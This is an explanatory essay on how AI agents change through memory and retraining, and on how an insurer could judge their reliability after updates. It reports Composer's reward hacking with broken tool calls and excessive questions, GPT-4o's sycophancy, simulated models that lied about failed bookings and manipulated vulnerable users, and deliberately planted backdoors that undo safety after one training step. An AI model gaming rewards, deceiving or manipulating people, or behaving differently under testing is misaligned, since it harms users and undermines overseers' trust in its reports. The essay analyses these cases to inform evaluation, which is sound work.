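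Some of the mistakes would be easy to make in a claims office. In one example, the memory software summarized two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither original email. In another example, the agent used an old postal code from memory even though the current conversation contained the correction.

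Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught at least 97% of the violations on the medical and university tasks, but it also raised many false alarms. The insurer could use a similar monitor to send doubtful claims to a person, if it had enough staff for the extra reading.

### What the trial has to cover

Memory can restore some of what is lost when a trial can only filter, most of all the ability to repair a fault. It works best when the repair fits in a sentence and the same kind of case will come back, and one entry in a shared store can correct all fifty copies of the agent. Memory can also preserve a custom such as phoning elderly customers, but only after somebody notices that the agent is breaking it. The supervisor regains some evidence from how the agent responds to correction, though a repeated mistake may come from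 a failed memory search rather than carelessness. Memory helps least with rearranging the job, because a note can record a better division of work but someone still has to think of it.

In exchange, the insurer gives up part of the advantage of fixed weights. If the agent wrote 80 notes during 200 clean claims, no single version of the system handled all 200, and the version that starts work after the trial has handled hardly any. A shared store of notes also spreads mistakes. If fifty copies each handle 200 claims a quarter and a bad note leads to the wrong decision on 2% of them, the insurer has 200 wrong decisions to find, whereas one handler with the same bad habit would make four.

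The insurer could freeze the memory at the end of the trial and test that version, but then the agent would stop learning. To let it keep learning, the insurer can borrow the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, saving a copy of the memory every month and testing the agent on the same 100 claims, once with the notes and once without. The set should include requests the agent ought to refuse and a few from an impatient manager. If the claims are independent and representative and the agent gets all of them right, its failure rate is below about 3% by the rule of three. If the agent does worse with the notes than without them, the insurer can restore last month's copy, which it couldn't do with the handler. An agent that moves to a new office with an empty memory should start its trial again.

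## What happens when developers retrain models on deployment data?

An agent's notes don't change its weights, but a developer can change them by retraining the model on deployment data, the records of its real use. After training on the supervisor's corrections, the next version of the claims agent might handle slow leaks correctly without looking anything up. *Position* (2026), a paper that favors continual learning in deployed agents, argues for such retraining on the grounds that feedback arrives anyway once a system is in use, and a developer who largely ignores it gives up performance for as long as the system runs.

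### From a correction to a new version

The developer starts by collecting records of what users asked for, what the model did and what happened next. GitHub, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, may record whether a programmer accepted or edited a suggestion, as well as any thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. The developer then chooses which records to use and converts the reactions into a reward signal, the score that training pushes the model to increase. In a common form of this training, each scored response changes the weights by

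step size × (score − average score) × (direction that makes the response more likely)

Retraining makes responses that score above average more likely and the rest less likely. After many such changes, the developer tests the new version, often tries it on a small share of users, and releases it if the results look good.

When the supervisor corrected the handler on the slow leak, she gave a reason, and the handler can apply it to a dripping boiler the same afternoon. What the agent learns depends on whether an engineer kept the example and how the scoring software rated it. By the time the correction affects the model's weights, the supervisor's reason may have been reduced to a score of −1.

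Developers also combine data from many workplaces. Suppose that 70% of the insurers using the agent like to phone customers before a refusal and 30% prefer to write. If the training data doesn't identify the insurer, training will favour phoning for all of them. A developer can avoid this by including each insurer's instructions in the examples, so that the model learns to follow the instructions in its context.

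After retraining a model, the developer sends the new weights to every copy, including thousands at firms that have never had a slow leak, so any scoring mistake by an engineer reaches them all.

### Whose corrections reach the developer?

The supervisor's corrections will probably never reach the developer's training data. Most of the large developers treat individual and business accounts differently, as OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) show. The *Data Use & Privacy Overview* for Cursor, a popular programming tool, sets out similar rules.

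| Developer | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on content unless the user opts out | No training by default; the organization can opt in |
| Anthropic | The user chooses in the settings | Outside the consumer terms |
| GitHub Copilot | Trains on interactions unless the user opts out, since April 24, 2026 | No training on Business or Enterprise interactions |
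| Cursor | No training if the user turns on Privacy Mode | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams |

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, writes that Anthropic's consumer terms moved from asking permission to using the data unless the user disables the setting. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, the company does not train on code or prompts sent to its coding tool under commercial terms unless the customer chooses to provide them, for example through its Development Partner Program.

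An insurer that builds its agent on OpenAI's API falls under the business terms, so OpenAI does not train on its data by default. *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* applies the same default to OpenAI's products for hospitals and teachers. A policyholder who asks ChatGPT at home whether her insurer cheated her may therefore influence the next model, while the insurer's supervisor, who knows the answer, does not.

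This arrangement makes sense because claims files contain medical reports and bank details. But some suppliers may not follow it. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) reports that standard clauses in business software agreements give AI vendors broad rights to train on financial records, legal documents and customer data. The insurer's agent may run on software from a small company with terms like these, even if the underlying model comes from a developer with stricter terms.

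The company that holds deployment data can also change owners. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes engineers noticing a potential problem in the weeks before, while they were developing an AI agent for SpaceX. An investigation does not establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX, but customers who agreed to Cursor's terms in 2025 probably didn't consider that SpaceX might later own the company.

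Developers can most easily train on workplace data when the workplace is their own. GitHub added records from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, to Copilot's training data, and says that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. The insurer could also pay to train a private version of its model on its own claims, if its supplier offers that.

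### A new version every five hours

Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, unusually fast, using its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning (RL), or training on rewards. Each round turns billions of tokens from users' sessions into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. The team then tests whether the new version has become worse in some unexpected way, and releases it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours.

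Composer keeps changing while people use it. A company that tried it for 12 weeks could encounter up to 400 versions, each with weights that stay fixed for about five hours. If the company kept Privacy Mode on, all of those versions would have learned from other people's work rather than the company's own.

Developers retrain quickly because reactions to the current version are the most useful for improving it. Older data describes mistakes that the model may no longer make. Training on real users also avoids having to simulate them, which Jackson and colleagues say is much harder than simulating computers.

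When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on its users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. If these are relative changes and 80% of edits had stayed before, about 81.8% would stay after retraining. That gain is modest, but worth having if a company can keep adding to it. Cursor's post gives no margins of error, and the company chose which results to publish. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company has since released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, so the figures describe an older model.

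Composer also found ways to raise its score without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, the model must write a correctly formatted request called a tool call. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

If success scores +1 and failure −1, a model that fails 80% of the time on some kind of task averages −0.6 per genuine attempt. A broken tool call receives no penalty, because the training software discards it. As training makes genuine failures less likely, broken calls replace them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

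The second trick, putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, looked more like good behavior than the first. Composer began doing this because part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. The rate of editing fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

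Probation gave the claims handler a reason to ask too few questions, whereas Composer asked too many because asking carried no penalty. An agent that learned to do the same in the claims office would refer every difficult claim to the supervisor and have an excellent record on the claims it handled itself.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish will complain. They regard each attempted hack as a bug report. That seems right for the two hacks they describe, since both left users without the code they wanted. The argument is less reassuring about hacks that users enjoy, because those users are less likely to complain.

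### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

Users liked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, when OpenAI first tried it on a small number of them. After the full release on April 24 and 25, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. (Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

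OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people can prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

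To see how a sensible addition could do this, suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to quit her job and sell candles. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the share of the total weight that goes to users' ratings, the scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once *w*, the weight on users' ratings, exceeds about 29%. Below that, adding the ratings does no visible harm in this case, so a developer could raise the weight several times without seeing a warning sign.

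OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so the ratings may explain only part of the flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

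The trial on real users was a particularly weak check. OpenAI uses such trials to look at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, so it was judging the model partly by the kind of reaction it had just trained the model to get. An insurer would make the same mistake if it told the handler to collect thank-you cards and then assessed her by how many she collected.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen enough of the problem to change the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Retraining in separate versions has the advantage that a developer can go back to an earlier one. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a fault that lasts a few days can reach many of them.

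OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems of personality or honesty block a release, even when the numbers look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because it had concluded that it focused too much on immediate reactions. Considering long-term satisfaction should help when the harm eventually becomes obvious to the user. The candle seller may regret the flattery within a year, but someone whose chatbot has confirmed all her political opinions may stay satisfied indefinitely.

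### The few users who reward bad behaviour

Researchers had shown in simulations that training on users' ratings could produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model behaved well in most of their scenarios at the start.

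In one scenario, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

In another, users talked to a chatbot as they might to a therapist. Most rewarded it for sensible advice, but some were gullible or overdependent and rewarded it for encouraging drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their backgrounds and gave harmful encouragement only to them. An inspector who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from this group.

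Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was nearly as harmful. Having another model filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but in some settings it led to subtler manipulation.

The simulated users were less varied than real ones, and the researchers wrote the users' vulnerabilities into the prompts, so the experiment can't show how often a commercial model would learn to target people. But it does give the insurer a reason to look separately at customers who are confused, recently bereaved or very trusting, because an average satisfaction score could hide what happens to them.

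### Lessons from failures that customers had thanked

A model can learn the wrong lesson without manipulating anyone, because people are often polite about failure. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) investigates what happens when a model trains on polite feedback every night. The preprint covers 127 simulated "lives", each lasting between six days and a year. In each life, a small language model worked on 30 tasks a day, and a judge chose which attempts it should train on overnight. Regular exams tested the model on tasks that never appeared in training.

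Most of the lives took place in a simulated online shop. The first experiment compared judges over 14 days, and the models initially averaged about 13 out of 100 on the exam.

| Who chose the lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark, using the true outcome | 63 |
| A rule that read the shopper's stated verdict without error | 42 |
| The model, judging its own work | 27 |
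| The model, after also hearing the shopper's reaction | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

Models that judged their own work improved at first, averaging 55 after a week, but then lost most of the gain. When five models that also received the shopper's feedback continued for a year, their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A manager who looked only at the first week would have concluded that the method worked.

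Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model to judge each attempt from the shopper's reaction. With more realistic shoppers, this judge sometimes scored a polite goodbye as approval. One shopper thanked the model for trying and left with nothing, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five lives with this judge collapsed after one night of training on such mistakes, and the models mostly stopped buying anything. An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five lives stayed close to the results with the best possible judge for two weeks, but then declined for unclear reasons and scored between 9 and 22 on day 60.

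Across 97 of the 14-day lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower final exam scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that every life with a larger share of failures ended with a lower score. Kongsilp warns that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Leaving out the lives where the benchmark chose the lessons weakens the correlation to −0.61.

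The first night gives cleaner evidence because no model could have collapsed yet. Seven of the 20 lives in the shop where a separate model read the reactions included a failure among the first night's lessons, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and in that life the model never learned anything.

In a second setting, the models worked in customer service for an airline and a shop. The simulated customers couldn't see the database the models were supposed to update, so they often thanked a model that had changed nothing. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons it chose were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training only on true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, perhaps because about three-quarters of those lessons came from the airline. Each group had only three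 lives, so the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

These models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, and a larger one might judge its own work better. The customers were also simulated, and success in the shop depended mostly on learning to complete a purchase. The insurer therefore can't use the percentages to predict what its agent would do. But a larger model would not solve the problem in the airline's database, because customers can't react to information they never had. A policyholder who receives money for a slow leak will thank the agent sincerely, since she has no reason to know that her policy excludes slow leaks.

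### Can rewards change what a model values?

The handler might become dishonest in a job that rewards dishonesty. Lawyers who bill by the hour can become less truthful about how they spend their time, and people who sell or negotiate for a living often get better at manipulating others. Some AI safety researchers worry that training a model on rewards from deployment could change it in a similar way.

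One argument is that retraining on deployment data changes who chooses the training tasks. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward cheating and add examples of honest behaviour. After release, customers choose the tasks based on the work they need done. If the developer keeps training on the results, the model becomes more like an agent that does well at those jobs, whatever doing well involves. A debt collector's agent, for example, might get higher scores by frightening people.

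The larger worry is that a model that learns to frighten debtors will also behave badly in other tasks. Training changes weights that the model also uses for those tasks, and researchers have found that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can cause bad behaviour in unrelated tasks, a result known as emergent misalignment. The model might then bully the insurer's customers or mislead the people who supervise it. If it also learned to value a high score as an end in itself, it might look for ways to interfere with the scoring.

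The argument could fail in several ways. Most jobs don't reward misconduct, and a lawyer who overbills her clients may still be honest with her children. A model's earlier training might also be strong enough to withstand a few bad incentives. The argument is most worrying if developers can't predict how lessons from one task will affect behavior in others, and if they don't limit how far repeated training can change a model from the version they tested.

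The evidence that rewards can shift a model's general tendencies is stronger than the evidence that they can give it new goals. GPT-4o, for example, became more flattering across many kinds of conversation. But a model can flatter people without valuing flattery, and nobody has shown that deployment rewards gave a commercial model new goals. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, retrained models wrote out private reasoning before they answered, and this reasoning was often skewed towards justifying whatever had earned a high reward. That resembles a person coming to believe a convenient justification, though the models might simply have learned to produce text that fits the answer.

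Retrained models in the same study often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The training may have taught them a narrow habit without changing their other behavior, or the tests may have missed a broader change. The insurer would want to know which was true before it used such a model for anything else.

Developers could add a short round of character training, which reinforces traits such as honesty, before each new release. A developer on Cursor's schedule would have to do this several times a day. Developers could also limit how far the weights may drift from a thoroughly tested version, or store most of what the model learns in written notes that people can read and delete. Another proposal is to have a monitor check each piece of work and to train only on work that passes, so that the model doesn't learn unsafe shortcuts.

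The experiments with safety examples and filters give some reason for caution about all of these. A monitor that catches only obvious manipulation leaves subtler manipulation in the training data, where training can still reward it. However, a developer that retrains often can correct a newly discovered fault sooner than one whose next version is six months away.

### Good supervision or learning to please

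Whether retraining resembles good supervision depends largely on who scores the work and what they can see. Suppose the insurer's agent earns +1 for a decision that someone approves and −1 for one they reject. Customers approve of 10% of correct refusals and 95% of wrongful payments, so correct refusals average −0.8 and wrongful payments average +0.9. Training on these scores teaches the agent to pay claims it should refuse. A supervisor who reads the policy approves of 95% of correct refusals and 20% of wrongful payments, so the averages become +0.9 and −0.6, and the same training teaches the agent to refuse those claims.

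Developers' data terms make it harder to train models on whether their work was correct. The people best placed to check a claims decision, for example, work at the insurer, whose records stay out of training by default. Ratings from individual users are much easier to collect. Programming is a partial exception, because a programmer with a personal account can run the code and see whether it works. This may help explain why Cursor's method produced improvements.

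Cursor relies on what people do as well as what they say. A programmer may thank Composer for an edit and then delete it, and the deletion is more informative than the thanks. Kongsilp suggests using purchases, returns and cancellations in the same way, although this is untested over long periods. For the insurer, the equivalent might be reopened claims, successful complaints and audit results. These take months to arrive, and a model retrained every five hours on immediate reactions will have changed hundreds of times by then.

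Retraining on even a careful supervisor's corrections can teach an agent to avoid mainly the errors she notices. Suppose the agent makes a visible error on 4% of claims and a hidden one on another 4%, and she catches 90% of the visible errors but only 10% of the hidden ones. She therefore corrects 4% of its decisions. Retraining on her corrections cuts the visible errors to 0.5% of claims but doesn't reduce the hidden ones, because she approved 90% of them. Her correction rate falls by almost four-fifths, from 4% to 0.85%, although the true error rate falls by less than half, from 8% to 4.5%.

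That agent is better than it was, and an insurer might reasonably be glad to have it. But if hidden errors also save time or please customers, training could make them more common while the supervisor's figures continue to improve. New handlers can similarly pick up an office's bad habits, but a handler may know she is taking a shortcut, and a colleague can ask her about it.

The insurer can reduce the problem by having someone other than the supervisor check a random sample of claims, in more depth than the supervisor has time for, and by keeping that sample out of the training data. If the developer trained on those checks, the agent would learn to satisfy the second reviewer as well. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would let a company's own corrections shape the model it uses. An insurer offered such a version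 should ask which staff reactions would count as rewards, and whether anyone would check the claims that drew no complaints.

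## Does a good record still count after retraining?

By the end of its trial, the agent has handled 200 claims in a row without a mistake, but only because people deal with every claim that has blurred photographs. The developer then releases a new version, retrained to read blurred photographs properly. The insurer can either keep the old version, with its known fault, or accept a new one that may be better but has no record yet, because the old version handled all 200 claims.

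Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem when they update their software. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) aims to reduce it. The usual methods for estimating a failure rate from experience assume that the rate is the same during the trial and afterwards. Any change to the software is therefore a reason to start counting again, and a manufacturer that updates its cars every month would never finish the trial.

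### Why an employee's record survives learning

The handler also changes during probation, but her employer still counts her earlier record after she takes a training course. One reason is that she changes gradually, and mostly in the area she was taught. An afternoon of training on blurred photographs won't make her forget that the policy covers burst pipes. She is also the same person afterwards, with the same conscience and interest in keeping her job, and she can explain what she now does differently.

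Her supervisor has also watched other people learn, and knows that someone who has just been told off for a careless payment may be too strict for a week or two, and that confidence can make people careless. All this usually makes last month's record a fair guide to next month's work, but it doesn't guarantee it. At the Italian bank, employees began taking more days off as soon as they were protected from dismissal.

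Retraining changes a model's weights gradually, but the effects may spread beyond the area the developer wanted to improve. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, and nothing stops new training from overwriting it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught a model one task and then updated it five times with other material. The model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned from the first task, but 84.8% when they mixed samples of the earlier material into each update.

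Two versions of a model usually share most of their training, so there is reason to expect them to behave alike. But the new version has no record of why the supervisor corrected the old one, and it can't alert her that its behavior has changed.

Experience with human learners doesn't help much either. Pacchiardi and colleagues list ways a learning system might surprise its developer. For example, a change in one tendency could alter another that seems unrelated, or progress in one skill could improve another. Someone who has supervised claims handlers for 20 years would not know to check whether an agent that has learned to read photographs has also become ruder to customers.

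### Can tests before an update guarantee behaviour after it?

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing a model before an update can't establish that it will stay aligned afterwards, if the tester sees only the model's responses. The paper calls a model aligned if it never gives any response on a forbidden list. An aligned model is robust to an update if it still gives none of those responses after a single training step, of any size, on a particular set of examples. The theorem holds however many questions the tester asks, even if the examples in the update are harmless.

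Models with different weights can give identical responses and still react differently to training. For example, suppose a model has only two weights and multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. It returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no test of their responses can distinguish the two models.

Training moves each weight in proportion to the other one, because the other one determines how much the move affects the output. If the input is 1 and the step adds 0.01 times the other weight, the two models become

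1.01 × 1.01 ≈ 1.02

10.001 × 0.2 ≈ 2.00

The same training changed the first model's output by 2% and doubled the second model's output. There are so many ways to rearrange a large network's weights without changing its responses that someone could choose one in which a single harmless training step makes the network give a particular forbidden response.

Bakman and colleagues also built such models, starting from two small language models with about 3 and 7 billion weights. They trained each one to give good answers until it went through one more training step, on 32 ordinary examples of people asking for help, and then to give bad ones. They then ran that step, and the table shows the results for the smaller model and an untampered copy.

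| Test | Ordinary model, before and after | Tampered model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97.5%, 97.3% | 95.4%, 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8%, 58.2% | 54.9%, 6.2% |
| Score on private facts it should withhold | 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% |

Before the step, the tampered model would have passed the same tests as the ordinary one. Afterwards, it answered most of the harmful requests and revealed everything it was supposed to have forgotten. The trap worked best when the step used examples similar to those the researchers had used to build it. When the step used school mathematics problems instead, the model still responded safely to 92.3% of the harmful requests. The researchers also couldn't build a working trap for a step one-tenth the size.

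A proof that such models can exist doesn't show that the insurer has one. Bakman and colleagues made theirs on purpose, and they don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models. The ordinary models barely changed after the same step, which is mildly reassuring, but retraining takes many steps. The paper also cites earlier research in which overfitting a model on as few as ten harmless examples undid its safety training.

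The insurer should worry about a deliberate trap if it has some reason to distrust its supplier. Otherwise, the theorem mainly means that the old version's behaviour can't guarantee how the new version will behave. The insurer has no guarantee about the handler either, since no interview can prove that she will still be honest after next week's course. Employers manage without one because they have seen thousands of people come back from courses, and the insurer needs similar experience with updated models.

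### A record of repairs

Software engineers distinguish between measuring how often an unchanged system fails and tracking a system that is repaired after each failure. Suppose the agent makes mistakes on claims 20, 60, 150 and 400, and the developer retrains it after each one. If the agent had stayed the same, four mistakes in 400 claims would suggest a failure rate of 1%. But the gaps between mistakes were 20, 40, 90 and 250 claims, so the later versions seem better. If the gaps keep growing at that pace, the next mistake should come after another 500 to 700 claims.

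That forecast depends on the next repair being like the earlier ones. In the simplest models of this kind, every repair removes one fault and adds none. A developer who has adjusted billions of weights can't show that the rest of the model works as before, as a programmer sometimes can after changing three lines of code. The gaps might also have grown because the claims became easier. The version in use on the day after the fourth repair also has no record of its own.

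A record of successive updates is better evidence about the developer's repairs than about the latest version. If a developer has released 40 updates and careful checks found that none made the agent worse, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that the next update has less than about a 7.5% chance of making it worse. This assumes that the next update is of the same kind, so it wouldn't apply if the developer had always corrected policy details and now wanted to retrain on customer ratings.

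### How much of the old record carries over?

The insurer can combine its confidence in the update with what it knows about the old version. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a cautious way to do this for equipment such as a nuclear reactor's protection system, where an operator replaces one program with another that is supposed to be better. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method calculates the worst failure rate compatible with them.

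For the insurer, the 200 clean claims support about 95% confidence that the old version failed on at most 1.5% of claims. Suppose it is also 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one on the same kinds of claim. In the worst case, the two doubts don't overlap, so there is a 15% chance that the new version is worse than 1.5%. It might then fail on every claim, so the expected failure rate could be as high as

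0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.015 ≈ 16%

That is absurdly pessimistic, but a few claims are enough to rule out an agent that always fails. After *n* clean claims by the new version, the worst case is the largest value of

[0.15*z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ + 0.85 × 0.015 × 0.985ⁿ] / [0.15(1 − *z*)ⁿ + 0.85 × 0.985ⁿ]

where *z* is the failure rate of a new version that turned out worse than 1.5%. The table compares this with an insurer that ignores the old record and starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely.

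| Clean claims by the new version | Worst expected failure rate, using the old record | Expected failure rate, starting again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The comparison is rough, because the middle column is deliberately pessimistic and the last one isn't, but the old record clearly helps most during the first few dozen claims. After that it is a disadvantage, because the middle column can never fall below 1.5%. The insurer said only that the old version was probably no worse than 1.5% and that the new one was probably no worse than that, and an agent that fails on exactly 1.5% of claims satisfies both statements. To get a lower figure, the insurer would need grounds for believing that the old version might have been much better than 1.5%.

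The insurer also has to justify its 90% figure. For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to damage it. At 50%, the worst case starts at 56% and only falls to 2.1% after 50 clean claims, which is no better than starting again.

An insurer could misjudge a retrained agent even if it were certain that the update helped. In the earlier example, 200 clean claims cut the chance that the agent was a bad one, with mistakes on 2% of claims, from 10% to 0.24%. The insurer might think it cautious to start the new version at 10% again and draw the same conclusion from another clean run.

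Littlewood and colleagues prove that this reasoning can be too optimistic. Retraining might have only partly repaired a bad agent, so that it now makes mistakes on 0.6% of claims. It would do less harm but be much harder to catch, with a 30% chance of getting through 200 claims without a mistake, compared with 1.8% before. After a clean run, the chance that the insurer has such an agent would therefore still be about 4%.

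### Why a safeguard preserves more of the record than retraining

However long the old record is, it can't make the insurer more confident in the new version than it is in the update itself. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues calculate the worst case for an assessor who believes, with probability *φ*, that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate was. Suppose the insurer wants a failure rate below 1% and initially had some confidence that both versions were below 0.1%. After an endless clean record for the old version and *n* clean claims by the new one, its confidence is at least

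*φ* × 0.999ⁿ / [*φ* × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − *φ*) × 0.99ⁿ]

If *φ* is 90%, confidence in the new version is 90% before it handles any claims, even if the old version handled ten million perfectly. It rises to 98% after the new version handles 200 claims without error.

Under a weaker assumption, without the words "whatever the old one's true failure rate was," Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues found that more good experience with the old system could eventually reduce the guaranteed confidence in the new one. Something similar can happen when a handler retires and her replacement comes from a course whose graduates are better than the people they replace nine times out of ten. If the retiring handler turns out to have been the best in the company's history, her replacement may well be the one in ten who isn't better.

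The stronger assumption is reasonable when a developer leaves the old system unchanged and adds an independent safeguard, such as a second program that can block a payment. The combined system then pays a bad claim only if the old one would have paid it too. It might block some good claims, which the insurer would have to count separately. This argument doesn't apply to retraining, which could change any decision. If adding a safeguard and retraining the model would fix the same fault equally well, the insurer keeps more of its evidence by adding the safeguard.

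### Incidents that become lessons

The claims that an agent got wrong are the most useful material for training and testing the next version, but the same claim doesn't work well for both. If a model has trained on 40 claims with blurred photographs and then decides all 40 correctly, it may have learned to read blurred photographs or just learned the answers to those 40. Bakman and colleagues note that someone with a bad model could make it pass any fixed test by adding the test questions to its training data.

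A supervisor naturally avoids this problem by explaining one leak claim to the handler and then watching how the handler decides the next one. A developer can do the same by training the model on 30 of the 40 claims and testing it on the other ten. If the new version decides all ten correctly, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 26% of such claims. With 20 claims held back and all decided correctly, that limit would fall to about 14%, but the model would have only 20 to learn from.

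Closely related cases also have to go in the same group. A model that has trained on four of five claims from the same leak has practically seen the fifth. Serious incidents may be too rare to divide. A developer with three examples of a new fraud might train on all three and invent others for the test, but people tend to invent cases with features they have already noticed.

Held-back claims also become a less reliable test each time the developer reuses them. If the developer tries 20 versions, and each has a 10% chance of passing without having learned the lesson, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes, and the developer will want to release that version. The developer should therefore keep a final set of claims that it uses only once, ideally held by someone other than the engineers.

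The insurer is well placed to test a retrained model on its supervisor's past corrections, because the business terms keep them out of the developer's training data. It also receives new claims every month, which nobody could have trained on. It loses this advantage if it opts in to training or pays for a version trained on its own claims, unless it first sets some claims aside for testing.

A test on held-back incidents shows only whether the developer repaired a known fault. To find new faults, the insurer should also include ordinary claims that the old version decided correctly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a risk that a model that keeps learning during repeated testing may learn from the tests to recognize formal questioning, and be more careful then than at other times. This is another reason to audit live claims only after the agent has decided them.

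### Retesting every update

A developer that releases a new version every few hours can't give each one a three-month trial, but it can quickly run each new version on old claims. The insurer could do the same with 1,000 stored claims and compare the decisions with those of the version it tested. On any claim, the new version can be wrong only if the old one was also wrong or the two disagree, so

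new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

If the old version fails on at most 1.5% of claims and the two versions give different answers on 12 of the 1,000, the new version's failure rate should be below about 2.7%, plus some allowance for chance. The supervisor then needs to read only those 12 claims. If the new version was right about 11 of them, the update was probably an improvement. The model may give different answers to the same claim on different runs, so the insurer should first measure how often the old version's answers change between runs.

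Testing the new version on stored claims keeps the old record useful after retraining, but only for similar claims. A stored file also can't show how a customer would have replied if the new version had asked her a different question.

The insurer should compare every update with the version that passed the trial. If it compared each update only with the previous version, ten updates that each changed 1% of decisions could together change up to 10%, though no single comparison would look alarming. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly suggests automatically requiring a new evaluation when a model drifts too far from its tested state, but says nobody has yet developed good measures of this drift.

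### Limiting how far an update can go

A developer could restrict the change in advance instead of measuring it afterwards. Liu and colleagues do this using the rounding that shrinks many models. A four-bit model has only 16 codes for its weights, so the developer rounds each weight to the nearest available value. If the values near a weight are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, anything between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. Their method trains new facts into the model by moving each weight only within the range that rounds to the same value. If someone rounds the updated weights again using the original scale, they get exactly the released file.

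The method wrote between 83% and 99% of a collection of facts into several published models. An operator can also remove an update completely by subtracting it, which makes it easy to return to the tested version. The insurer could check that the file is the same as the one tested.

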